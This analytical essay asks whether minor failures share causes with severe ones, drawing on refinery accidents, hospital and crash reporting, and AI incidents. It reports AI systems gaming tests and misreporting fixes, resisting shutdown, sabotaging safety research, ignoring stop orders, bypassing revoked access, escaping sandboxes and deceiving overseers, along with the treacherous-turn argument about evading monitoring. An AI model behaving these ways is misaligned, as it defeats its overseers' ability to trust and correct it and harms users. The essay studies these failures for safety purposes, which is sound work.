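In 2007, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker reported on safety at BP's American refineries. It found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The company had taken improving injury rates as a sign that these risks were under control. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, strains and cuts, and a refinery can get better at preventing those while its instruments and alarms deteriorate.

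Texas City is often cited as a refutation of the triangle, and it does refute the idea that few minor injuries mean little danger. But there were warnings before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. Liquid levels in the tower had also run high during most previous start-ups. These events were minor only in that nobody died. If BP had treated them as seriously as its injury rate, it would have had good reason to replace the stack.

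Research on other plants fits this account. Aloisio and Marais cite a study of more than 1,000 incidents in the Greek petrochemical industry. It found that individual errors contributed more to injuries and absences, while organisational problems such as poor procedures and training contributed more to material damage. Their own comparison found shared causes among accidents including Texas City, but it left out everyday accidents such as falls from ladders, so it can't show whether those falls could have predicted the explosion.

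### When a near miss reassures people

A minor event that shares a cause with major accidents is useful only if people treat it as a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people do in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive through a possible storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had already come through similar conditions undamaged chose to drive more often than those who did not, although both groups had the same information about the odds of damage.

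The participants already knew the odds, so the earlier luck should have made no difference. If the odds had been unknown, a few safe trips would have been a reason to lower their estimate of the danger slightly. Dillon and Tinsley also found that people rated the manager of a spacecraft project more highly when the project escaped failure by chance than when it failed after the same decisions.

These were simulations with little at stake, and the effect can reverse. In later experiments about hurricanes with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss stressed how close the damage had come. The wording of a record may therefore matter as much as its existence. Readers are probably less likely to relax after reading "the vapour did not ignite because the wind was blowing away from the furnace" than after reading "no harm done".

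### The same hazard

Hale's own proposal fits this evidence better than Heinrich's triangle does. As Wright describes it, he would draw a separate triangle for each type of event, starting with a particular deviation and following it through the points at which someone could still stop it, up to the worst outcome. A minor gas leak would belong in the same triangle as a gas explosion, but a fall on the stairs would belong in another, even if it happened in the same workplace. A small event is informative about a large one when the same hazard could have produced both.

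Heinrich's ratio was originally close to this. Wright notes that Heinrich's 330 accidents were of the same kind and involved the same person. Bird included different industries and types of accident, and much of the later confusion comes from treating a total across many hazards as if it described a single hazard.

Some direct tests also support this. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) looked only at Dutch trains that had passed a red signal, and found that accidents and near misses had the same pattern of causes. Whether a train that passes a red signal hits anything depends largely on the track layout, which has nothing to do with why the driver missed the signal.

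An American study of 371 reported blood transfusion errors, which Wright also reviews, grouped near misses by the harm they could have done. Near misses that could have killed or injured a patient did not differ significantly in their causes from errors that did. At the lowest level, where no ill effects occurred or were likely, the causes of near misses and actual events differed. The study used an even stricter standard of significance than Wright's, so the lack of a significant difference among the more serious cases is weak evidence on its own that they share causes.

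Nobody had tested Hale's version as a whole when Wright reviewed it, and she noted that Hale did not say what makes two sequences of events similar enough to share a triangle. They might involve the same job, such as driving a train, or the same type of event, such as passing a red signal. Passing a red signal is a fairly clear case, because railways have long treated it as its own category and know what it can lead to. In an industry without such categories, someone has to work out which small events belong with which disasters, possibly before any disaster has happened.

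## Whether small and severe AI failures share causes

AI has few such categories, and few severe AI accidents have been publicly investigated for their causes, so a comparison like Wright's, across hundreds of events, would be hard to repeat. Researchers can still compare AI failures that look alike. Unlike railway operators, they can also train a small fault into a system on purpose and see what else goes wrong.

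### Mistranslations on Facebook and Instagram

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement and wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement without asking an Arabic speaker to read the post, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (Incident 72). They released him after a few hours.

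*Incident 415* in the AI Incident Database concerns the same feature. On 28 July 2020, the broadcaster Thai PBS streamed a candle-lighting ceremony for the King of Thailand's birthday on Facebook, and Facebook's translation tool changed "birthday" to "Memorial Day", as if the king had died. Viewers were furious, and some wanted Thai PBS's executives to resign. Facebook apologised and temporarily turned off automatic translation.

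A similar error on Instagram, which has the same owner, did almost no harm. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 447*, an English translation made a footballer's Spanish comment on his wife's post seem "X-rated", and some fans found it amusing.

The harm depended mostly on who read the mistranslation and what they could do about it. The worker's post reached the police, and his photo made the false caption more believable because, according to another report in the AI Incident Database, attackers had used similar bulldozers. The Thai error could also have ended worse, since Thai law allows up to 15 years in prison for insulting the monarchy.

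Whether these errors share a cause depends on how specifically the cause is described. Facebook blamed the Thai error on court wording, the special vocabulary Thais use for royalty, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Arabic error involved a misread word. Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"* quotes the newspaper Haaretz, whose Arabic-speaking sources thought the software had confused the greeting with a verb meaning "to hurt". *"Good morning" considered dangerous*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, called that account puzzling. The exact fault is therefore uncertain, but fixing the royal vocabulary would not have corrected it.

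The errors have more in common as product failures. In each case the software produced a wrong translation and showed it to people who relied on it. McGregor uses the arrest to argue that developers launching a translation feature can't prevent every such error, but can make it clear that a machine produced the text. The footballer's comment would have supported the same advice just as well. The advice also matters because of the number of translations. Quartz reported that Facebook translated about 4.5 billion posts a day, so even if only one in a hundred million were mistranslated as a threat, there would be 45 a day.

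The pair is weak evidence about early warnings because the arrest came almost three years before the Thai caption, so the milder error gave no warning of the worse one. The arrest also apparently didn't lead to changes that prevented the milder error.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

With GPT-4o, the mild failure drew public attention before most of the severe allegations, and OpenAI explained it. On 25 April 2025 the company updated the version of the model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of it praising absurd business plans and, in one widely shared case, congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

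OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In this kind of training, the model produces answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

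Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training can therefore produce flattery even if nobody wants it. Google's Smart Reply had a similar problem when its engineers trained it to find common replies instead of ones people wanted.

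OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on automated evaluations, and users in a small live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery to weigh against the good results. It released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had given the testers' early warning less weight than results that partly measured how much people enjoyed being flattered.

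The severe failures in this comparison are allegations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had designed it to foster dependence. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides, and the plaintiffs described the model as dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death, arguing among other things that he had misused the product.

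If the plaintiffs are right, the same training pressure could produce both praise for a silly business plan and encouragement of a suicidal teenager, depending on who was talking to the model. That would be a much closer match between minor and severe failures than the mistranslations offer. But Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents allege that GPT-4o already had the trait. Withdrawing the update returned users to an earlier version of the same model, which would have removed what the update added but not any such trait that was there before.

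### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used bus cameras to record 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

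Nobody was hurt in these 19 cases, so they rank lowest by actual severity, but the same manoeuvre a few seconds earlier or later could have hurt someone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, meaning that it formally notified the regulator of a safety defect and corrected it with new software.

Counting cars that pass stopped school buses is more like counting trains that pass red signals on Dutch railways than like adding up all minor accidents. Passing a stopped school bus is one well-defined event with one obvious worst outcome, and whether a child is in the way has little to do with why the car failed to stop. American law also lets the regulator act on an unreasonable risk before anyone is injured.

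The record was less useful for finding the cause. At least five of the Austin violations happened after Waymo had changed its software to solve the problem, and the district reported others after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026. The count of violations showed that the cars were dangerous and that the first fix had not worked, but engineers couldn't learn from it what to change. Because no child had been hit, there was no severe accident whose causes could be compared with those of the violations, so the case supports the common-cause hypothesis only by common sense.

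### Training a small fault into a model

Experiments can give more direct evidence about causes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

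Two comparisons tested what had caused the change. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class on computer security. The code was equally bad in both insecure sets, but only in the original set did the assistant write it without telling the user. Plausibly, the model learned something general about what kind of assistant it was supposed to be.

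*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found that training models on bad medical advice raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 40%. Like security holes, though, bad medical advice is not a minor failure. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to minor failures because it used low-stakes tasks. The researchers wrote more than 1,000 examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was for, such as by stuffing a text with words that a grader is known to count. After training on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions, and in some tests it tried to avoid being shut down.

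In these studies the researchers supplied the bad examples themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) let the fault develop during training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reports success.
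2. They trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable to such tricks.
3. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of other kinds of misbehaviour, which nobody had trained or told it to engage in.
4. They asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work.

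Faking a passed test is a minor failure that programmers who use AI agents often encounter. In this experiment, it occurred alongside sabotage of safety research, and both behaviors came from the same stretch of training.

The common-cause hypothesis is more likely to hold for failures within one AI model than for accidents within one company. A refinery's stairs and pressure valves are physically separate, so an employer can repair one and neglect the other. But a language model uses one set of weights for everything it writes, and training that rewards a trick in one task can change how the model behaves in all the others. Even if the hypothesis is true within a model, it would explain little about failures in separate products or errors with a purely local cause, like the email signature in Google's data.

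The experiments also give a reason not to rely on counting small failures. MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Two models can therefore commit the same small fault equally often even if one is far more dangerous, and a list of faked test results would not show which. The same problem arises with Betley's two sets of insecure code.

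These results all came from laboratory experiments, and the severe ones were mostly answers to questions or actions in simulated settings. Developers have trouble tracing the causes of failures outside such experiments, even with full access to their own systems. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions had caused this, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

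### Scheming in the wild

Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers or users don't want. Until recently, most evidence of it came from staged tests. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for it in ordinary use. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they collected 3.39 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm and included a screenshot or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored each of the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how strongly it showed scheming or related behaviour. The researchers counted the 895 posts that scored 5 or more as credible. After merging posts about the same event, they had 698 incidents.

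| Score | Meaning, in brief | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor in scope or somewhat doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As above, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

The one incident that scored 8 began when an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, which is widely used free software. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain it, rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which had not explicitly asked for such an attack. More typical cases involved coding agents that ignored an order to stop or reported a bug as fixed when it was not. After its operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord,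 one agent kept posting through another agent's account.

Most of the harm was slight or easy to undo, largely because these agents work with code and files that have backups. The harm was worse where there was no backup or the agent had access to something valuable. Google's programming tool Antigravity was asked to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard disobeying instructions, getting around safeguards and lying to users as precursors of more serious scheming. They conclude that these tendencies will do much more damage as people give agents control of more important systems, and they compare their method to near-miss reporting in aviation.

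Minor failures are precursors to serious ones only if both have the same cause, and the evidence that they do is thin. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the most damaging failures may be ordinary mistakes; the agent that wiped the drive, for example, probably misunderstood the request. The most serious case in the collection is a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, in which an OpenAI chatbot allegedly validated paranoid beliefs. That looks more like GPT-4o's sycophancy than like scheming. If the small incidents are scheming and the large ones are mistakes, the small ones aren't obviously precursors to the large ones.

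The data come from posts on X, which also limits what they can show. People on X are more likely than most to be programmers, and they post what they find dramatic. Employees often can't share what happened at work. The researchers think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than they counted. They don't know how many interactions went normally, so they can't calculate a rate. Screenshots can be fake, though the scoring was designed to filter out doubtful ones. As a check, two people scored 52 posts, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they had agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the scores, but it doesn't address how people chose what to post.

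The trend is harder to dismiss, at least for the first few months. Incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. New agents came out during the same months, so people may have been using them more. Growth then slowed. The Centre's later figures, quoted by Hindustan Times, show 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Such a small increase over five months does not suggest that the underlying problem was still growing as fast, although people may also have lost interest in posting about it.

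Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, after weeks of smaller warnings and after training that had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. These warnings came from inside the company and concerned closely related behaviour, so they are much better evidence of shared causes than a rise in complaints on X. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases from training and testing, along with a new system for tracking such behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking, just to get a citation.

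Anthropic's four disclosures between July and September 2026 describe failures that began with the same mistake, but the damage depended on what each model happened to reach. According to Hindustan Times, each involved a model that had unintended access to the real internet during a cybersecurity test. One model read a user's personal information. Another found a real business whose name resembled its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems installed.

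Analysts who expect warnings to build up gradually can rate such cases on a scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rated that summer's incidents at Level 2. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 2 as isolated or sporadic incidents, Level 3 as consistent patterns across different uses, and Level 5 as a breakdown of control with harm occurring on a large scale. Such a scale is useful if failures worsen one level at a time.

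### Failures that give no small warning

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that small failures might not come before severe ones. If an AI system has goals that its developers would reject, and is capable enough to understand its position, it does better by cooperating until nobody can stop it, because the developers would correct it or shut it down if it misbehaved while it was weak. A system with good goals would also behave well, so developers can't tell from good behaviour in testing which kind they have. Bostrom called the moment when a system with unwanted goals stops cooperating the treacherous turn.

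The argument can be put in terms of probability. Let U mean that a system is unsafe and C that it has a clean record. Then

P(U|C) = P(C|U) P(U) / [P(C|U) P(U) + P(C|not U) P(not U)]

An absence of small failures is reassuring only to the extent that an unsafe system would be likely to produce them. To use invented numbers, suppose the developers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, and that a safe system always has a clean record. If testing would reveal small failures in 90% of unsafe systems, a clean record lowers that chance to about 1%. If testing would reveal them in only 10% of unsafe systems, a clean record lowers it to only about 9%.

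Bostrom also imagined how a record of small failures could mislead people. In his scenario, early driverless vehicles crash and early military drones hit the wrong targets. Investigators find that the machines were not smart enough, and smarter machines have fewer accidents, so people conclude that more intelligence means more safety. That is true of accidents caused by too little intelligence, but not of a system smart enough to hide what it is doing, because its record would improve too.

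AI systems are unlikely to become perfect deceivers overnight, so there should be a period in which they deceive people badly and get caught. The cases on X suggest that this period has already begun. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something. In five of these, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from the logs, so routine checks could have caught them all.

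This is a fair answer to the claim that there will be no warnings at all, but it doesn't show that warnings will continue. The catalogued cases lack an agent that defeats the monitoring, and a case with such an agent would be kept out of the catalogue. Shaffer Shane and colleagues face a similar gap. They found no examples of models deliberately underperforming in tests or pretending to be better behaved during training, but they point out that ordinary users would never see such behaviour because it occurs in tests and training.

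Some severe failures may also have no small form because they cause no harm until every step succeeds. If an attack takes ten steps and failing at any of them ends it, a model that succeeds at each step half the time will complete the attack about once in a thousand attempts, while one that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete it in about 35% of attempts. An archive of harms would be almost empty for the first model, and the second might be only a version or two later. A log of failed attempts would show the danger growing, but only if the developer counted attempts that harmed nobody.

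Other failures could arise from many systems acting together. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in November 2026 that the loss of control seen in computer networks could easily occur in financial markets, Hindustan Times reported. Thousands of trading agents that sell when prices fall could cause a crash by selling at once, yet a report on any one of them would record no fault because each was behaving normally.

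The last difficulty is that people fix small failures, and a fix can remove the symptom while leaving the cause. Facebook switched off its translation feature in 2018 and again in January 2020, according to the report in the AI Incident Database. In the January case, Reuters reported, the software had turned the name of China's leader, Xi Jinping, into an obscenity when translating from Burmese. Facebook said its Burmese data did not contain the name, so the system had guessed. Six months later, the system made another wrong guess, this time about a king, in the Thai broadcast. Something similar may have happened with the barriers that keep models inside their test environments. An OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped before and that "we always try to patch them", according to The Decoder.

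MacDiarmid and colleagues produced this effect in a controlled setting. After the model had learned to cheat, they gave it ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations. It then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. In a real product, this training would have removed most of the small failures that users could notice and report, but left the more serious ones.

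## Whether recording small failures draws attention from serious ones

Even if some small AI failures share causes with severe ones, someone has to find those few among the rest. Investigators could spend so long on awkward email suggestions that they miss a dangerous fault. The public and politicians could also hear so much about trivial errors that they stop worrying about grave ones. There is good evidence that large volumes of minor reports strain investigators, but much less evidence that this strain has made them miss serious cases. There is almost no direct evidence on whether hearing about trivial errors reduces public concern about grave ones, and the most closely related studies give little reason to expect that it does.

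### The arithmetic of triage

Suppose an archive receives 10,000 reports of AI failures a month, roughly what NASA receives about aviation. Ten of them are precursors of severe failures. Software screens the reports before anyone reads them. It catches 90% of the precursors and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (All these numbers except NASA's are invented.) The screen then flags

0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 = 9 + 499.5 ≈ 509 reports

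Only nine of the flagged reports, or 1.8%, are real precursors. Reviewing the flagged reports at half an hour each takes about 254 hours a month, which is full-time work for nearly two people. The screen misclassifies only a small share of reports, but precursors are so rare that false alarms outnumber the ones it catches by about 55 to one.

Many of the reports will describe faults that other people have also reported. Suppose the 10,000 reports cover 2,000 different faults, and each precursor is a separate fault that only one person reported. If software first groups the reports by fault, the screen has to process only 2,000 groups, and staff read one summary for each group it flags.

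| Procedure | Items a person reads | Precursors among them | Share that are precursors | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every report | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| Screen, then read | 509 | 9 | 1.8% | 254 |
| Group duplicates, screen, then read | 109 | 9 | 8.3% | 54 |
| Screen, then read, after 10,000 more trivial reports arrive | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 504 |

Grouping cuts the work by almost four-fifths without losing a precursor. The last row shows the dilution that worries critics of recording small failures. If the archive lowers its threshold and receives another 10,000 reports, none of them precursors, the staff need twice as long to find the same nine. If they still have only 254 hours and pick flagged reports at random, they will find four or five.

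That result depends on the extra reports containing no precursors. If they contained ten, the same 254 hours would again yield about nine. So the number of small reports matters less than how many of them contain precursors, and nobody knows that number for AI.

Grouping also has risks that the table leaves out. If software files a new fault under a familiar nuisance, nobody may ever read the report. If all ten precursor reports describe one fault, grouping them may leave only one chance to catch it instead of ten. This is another reason to let a rising count trigger a review.

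### Hospitals that record almost everything

England's health service records far more small events than any AI archive. According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), staff and others recorded 804,069 patient safety incidents between January and March 2026. The severity of physical harm is available for 739,846 of them:

| Worst physical harm to a patient | Incidents | Share |
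|---|---|---|
| None | 473,479 | 64% |
| Low | 223,409 | 30.2% |
| Moderate | 35,221 | 4.76% |
| Severe | 3,611 | 0.49% |
| Fatal | 4,126 | 0.56% |

Reading all 804,069 reports at half an hour each would take about 400,000 hours, while reading only the severe and fatal ones would take under 4,000. NHS England says hospitals and national staff can use the harm grades to look at the most serious incidents first. This keeps minor reports from drawing attention away from serious ones, but it leaves precursors until last, because a precursor is by definition an event that did little harm.

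Researchers have complained for years about the volume of healthcare incident reports. In *What to do With Healthcare Incident Reporting Systems* (2013), Pham, Girard and Pronovost list an excess of reports among the systems' limitations, though they also think the systems give valuable insights into how patients come to harm. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* summarises a 2016 article that describes local and national systems as overwhelmed and suggests concentrating on what each hospital can learn from its own reports.

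The safety researcher Carl Macrae wrote that in healthcare "we collect too much and do too little", according to the summary in Patient Safety Learning's *The problem with incident reporting*. Health services had spent 15 years building forms, databases and categories, and he wanted them to spend the next 15 investigating incidents and sharing what they learned.

*Opportunities for incident reporting* was a reply from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from English and Welsh primary care. The group agreed that simply aiming for more reports was a mistake, but it had developed a method for learning from existing ones. Both sides think someone has to analyse the reports, and a health service that collected half as many could still fail to do it.

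None of this shows that harmless incidents caused anyone to overlook a serious one. To show that, a researcher would have to find serious incidents that reviewers missed or reached late, then check whether the volume of minor reports was the reason.

The same statistics show that a system can receive too many reports from some places and too few from others. All 205 NHS trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and similar services, recorded incidents that quarter. Only 573 of 6,235 general practices did, and they recorded 1,554 incidents between them. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports from hospitals, but general practices would still report almost nothing. Rates at acute care trusts ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, though NHS England warns that a high rate may reflect openness more than danger.

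### Raising the threshold for car crashes and data breaches

American road-safety regulators recently decided that they were collecting too much crash data. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles or ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under human supervision. At first, companies had to report every crash of an automated vehicle on a public road, however slight, but an amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed this requirement.

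Under the new rules, companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated vehicles, a crash after which a vehicle needs towing also counts. A lesser crash of an automated vehicle goes into a monthly report, but only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- the property damage will probably exceed $1,000
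- no other vehicle was involved
- the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object

The last two conditions matter more than the dollar figure. A robotaxi that scrapes a bollard still generates a report even if the repair costs $200, but one that another driver nudges at a red light does not. The rule excludes many cases in which the automated car was standing still and probably did nothing wrong. It is better at finding faults than a damage threshold alone because it depends partly on what caused the crash.

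In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA explains that, after reviewing thousands of reports, it believes "fender bender" reports are less likely to provide information it can act on, and that dropping them lets it direct resources towards more severe events. The agency's view deserves some weight because it has years of relevant experience and is describing its own work, though this is its judgement rather than a measured result.

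The published savings don't measure investigators' time either. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year preparing reports, down from 31,319. Saving companies time was one of the aims. The agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

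Duplicates are the clearest evidence that surplus reports caused problems. Under the old rules, a vehicle's manufacturer, its operator and the developer of its software might all report the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says that these duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes confused staff, who could not immediately tell that a report described a crash they already knew about. Now one company can report for all of them unless another has materially different information. This change removes repetition without excluding any crash for being too small.

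The narrower rules can miss serious events. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing, although such a crash may have been violent. When the public commented on the rules in 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses, partly because this would increase the burden on companies. The school district's cameras recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin, but this system would not have picked them up because the cars hit nobody. The agency says it also relies on consumer complaints and media reports, which is reasonable if someone has filmed the incident.

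NHTSA still collects reports of small crashes. It expects about 5,425 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles each year, 2,615 of them in the slower monthly category. Putting minor crashes on a separate schedule is a simple way to keep them from drawing immediate attention away from severe ones.

European data-protection law offers another compromise. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must keep its own record of every personal data breach. It must also notify a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and it must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, mainly to reduce paperwork, that organisations should notify regulators only of high-risk breaches and have 96 hours to do so.

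Supporters of a high threshold can cite this proposal as a sign that the current threshold brings in too many minor notices. But both the current and proposed thresholds depend on what a breach could do. A stolen file of medical records can count before anyone misuses it, whereas most legal thresholds for AI incidents require the harm to have happened. The law also already separates a company's internal log from its reports to a regulator, so the company can record a small breach without taking up the regulator's time.

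### The surgical staplers

The American system for medical devices shows what can go wrong when a regulator handles bulk reports badly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million device reports each year, most of them about malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, so these failures are small only in that the patient escaped serious harm.

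Around 2000, about 15 FDA staff were reviewing thousands of medical device reports a month. In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the former FDA official Larry Kessler says many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He helped create alternative summary reporting, which let manufacturers of some well-understood devices send a spreadsheet every few months instead of individual reports, so that reviewers could quickly look for new problems or sudden increases in known ones.

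This was a sensible response to the problem in the triage example. But KFF Health News reported that the spreadsheets went into a database only the FDA could see, and that the scheme grew to cover 108 devices. Even Robert Califf, who was the agency's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of it.

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were among the first devices in the scheme. When one fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the FDA's public database and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden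 one received nearly 10,000.

According to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, the FDA later acknowledged more than 56,000 undisclosed stapler malfunctions from 2011 to 2018, out of nearly 110,000 malfunctions and injuries. The agency began a review of stapler safety soon after the first story ran, ended the scheme in 2019 and released 5.7 million of the hidden records. By October 2021 it had moved staplers to a category with more oversight.

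Deaths always had to go into the public database, and RAPS's *FDA flags 41,000 adverse event reports* counts 366 deaths and almost 9,000 serious injuries among the individual reports from January 2011 to March 2018. Surgeons could see from those reports that staplers were sometimes dangerous, but they could not see how often staplers malfunctioned. A record of small failures is supposed to provide that kind of information.

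This case supports both sides. Fifteen people could not sensibly read thousands of near-identical reports a month, so investigators were under real strain. The FDA defended the scheme, saying that it made reviews more efficient without making them worse. But summaries alone didn't lead the agency to act quickly. It held tens of thousands of stapler reports for years and reclassified the devices only after journalists drew attention to them, though publicity may not have been the only reason. Since the relevant reports were about staplers, it's hard to argue that trivial reports had distracted the FDA from the problem.

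A summary can also mislead people who count reports. Under a related exemption, makers of pelvic mesh could file a single "injury" report with a spreadsheet attached. One spreadsheet listed 1,175 injured patients, according to KFF Health News, but the report looked like one injury in the public database.

The FDA's current programme, which began in 2018, fixes the most obvious of these faults. Manufacturers of eligible devices file one summary per quarter for each combination of brand, model and type of problem. Each summary gives the number of malfunctions it covers, and anyone can read it in the public database, according to the FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. The agency's 2018 order, the FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018), still requires individual reports in several situations:

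- a death or serious injury
- the first malfunction of a new type for that device
- a malfunction that is the subject of certain recalls, until the recall ends
- a malfunction like one that has required urgent action to protect the public, until the manufacturer has dealt with the problem

Most types of device also have to exist for two years before they qualify, because the FDA wants more timely and detailed information about new ones.

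Some consumers objected in advance that summaries would make malfunctions less visible. The public counts address much of that objection, but a count gives less information than a full description of each event, and quarterly reports arrive later than individual ones did.

For AI, the most useful part of the FDA's approach is its rule about new types of malfunction. Repeated failures don't need a full entry under either the FDA's summaries or the AI Incident Database's variants, but the FDA requires an individual report the first time a failure appears, even if it hurt nobody. That directs attention to novelty, which a severity score doesn't measure. The rule would be harder to apply to AI systems, because someone has to decide whether a failure is new, and a chatbot can fail in far more ways than a stapler can.

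### Public concern

The public has no queue of reports to triage, but people might have a limited capacity for worry, and frequent stories about silly AI errors might use some of it up. The stories might also make AI seem too incompetent to be dangerous.

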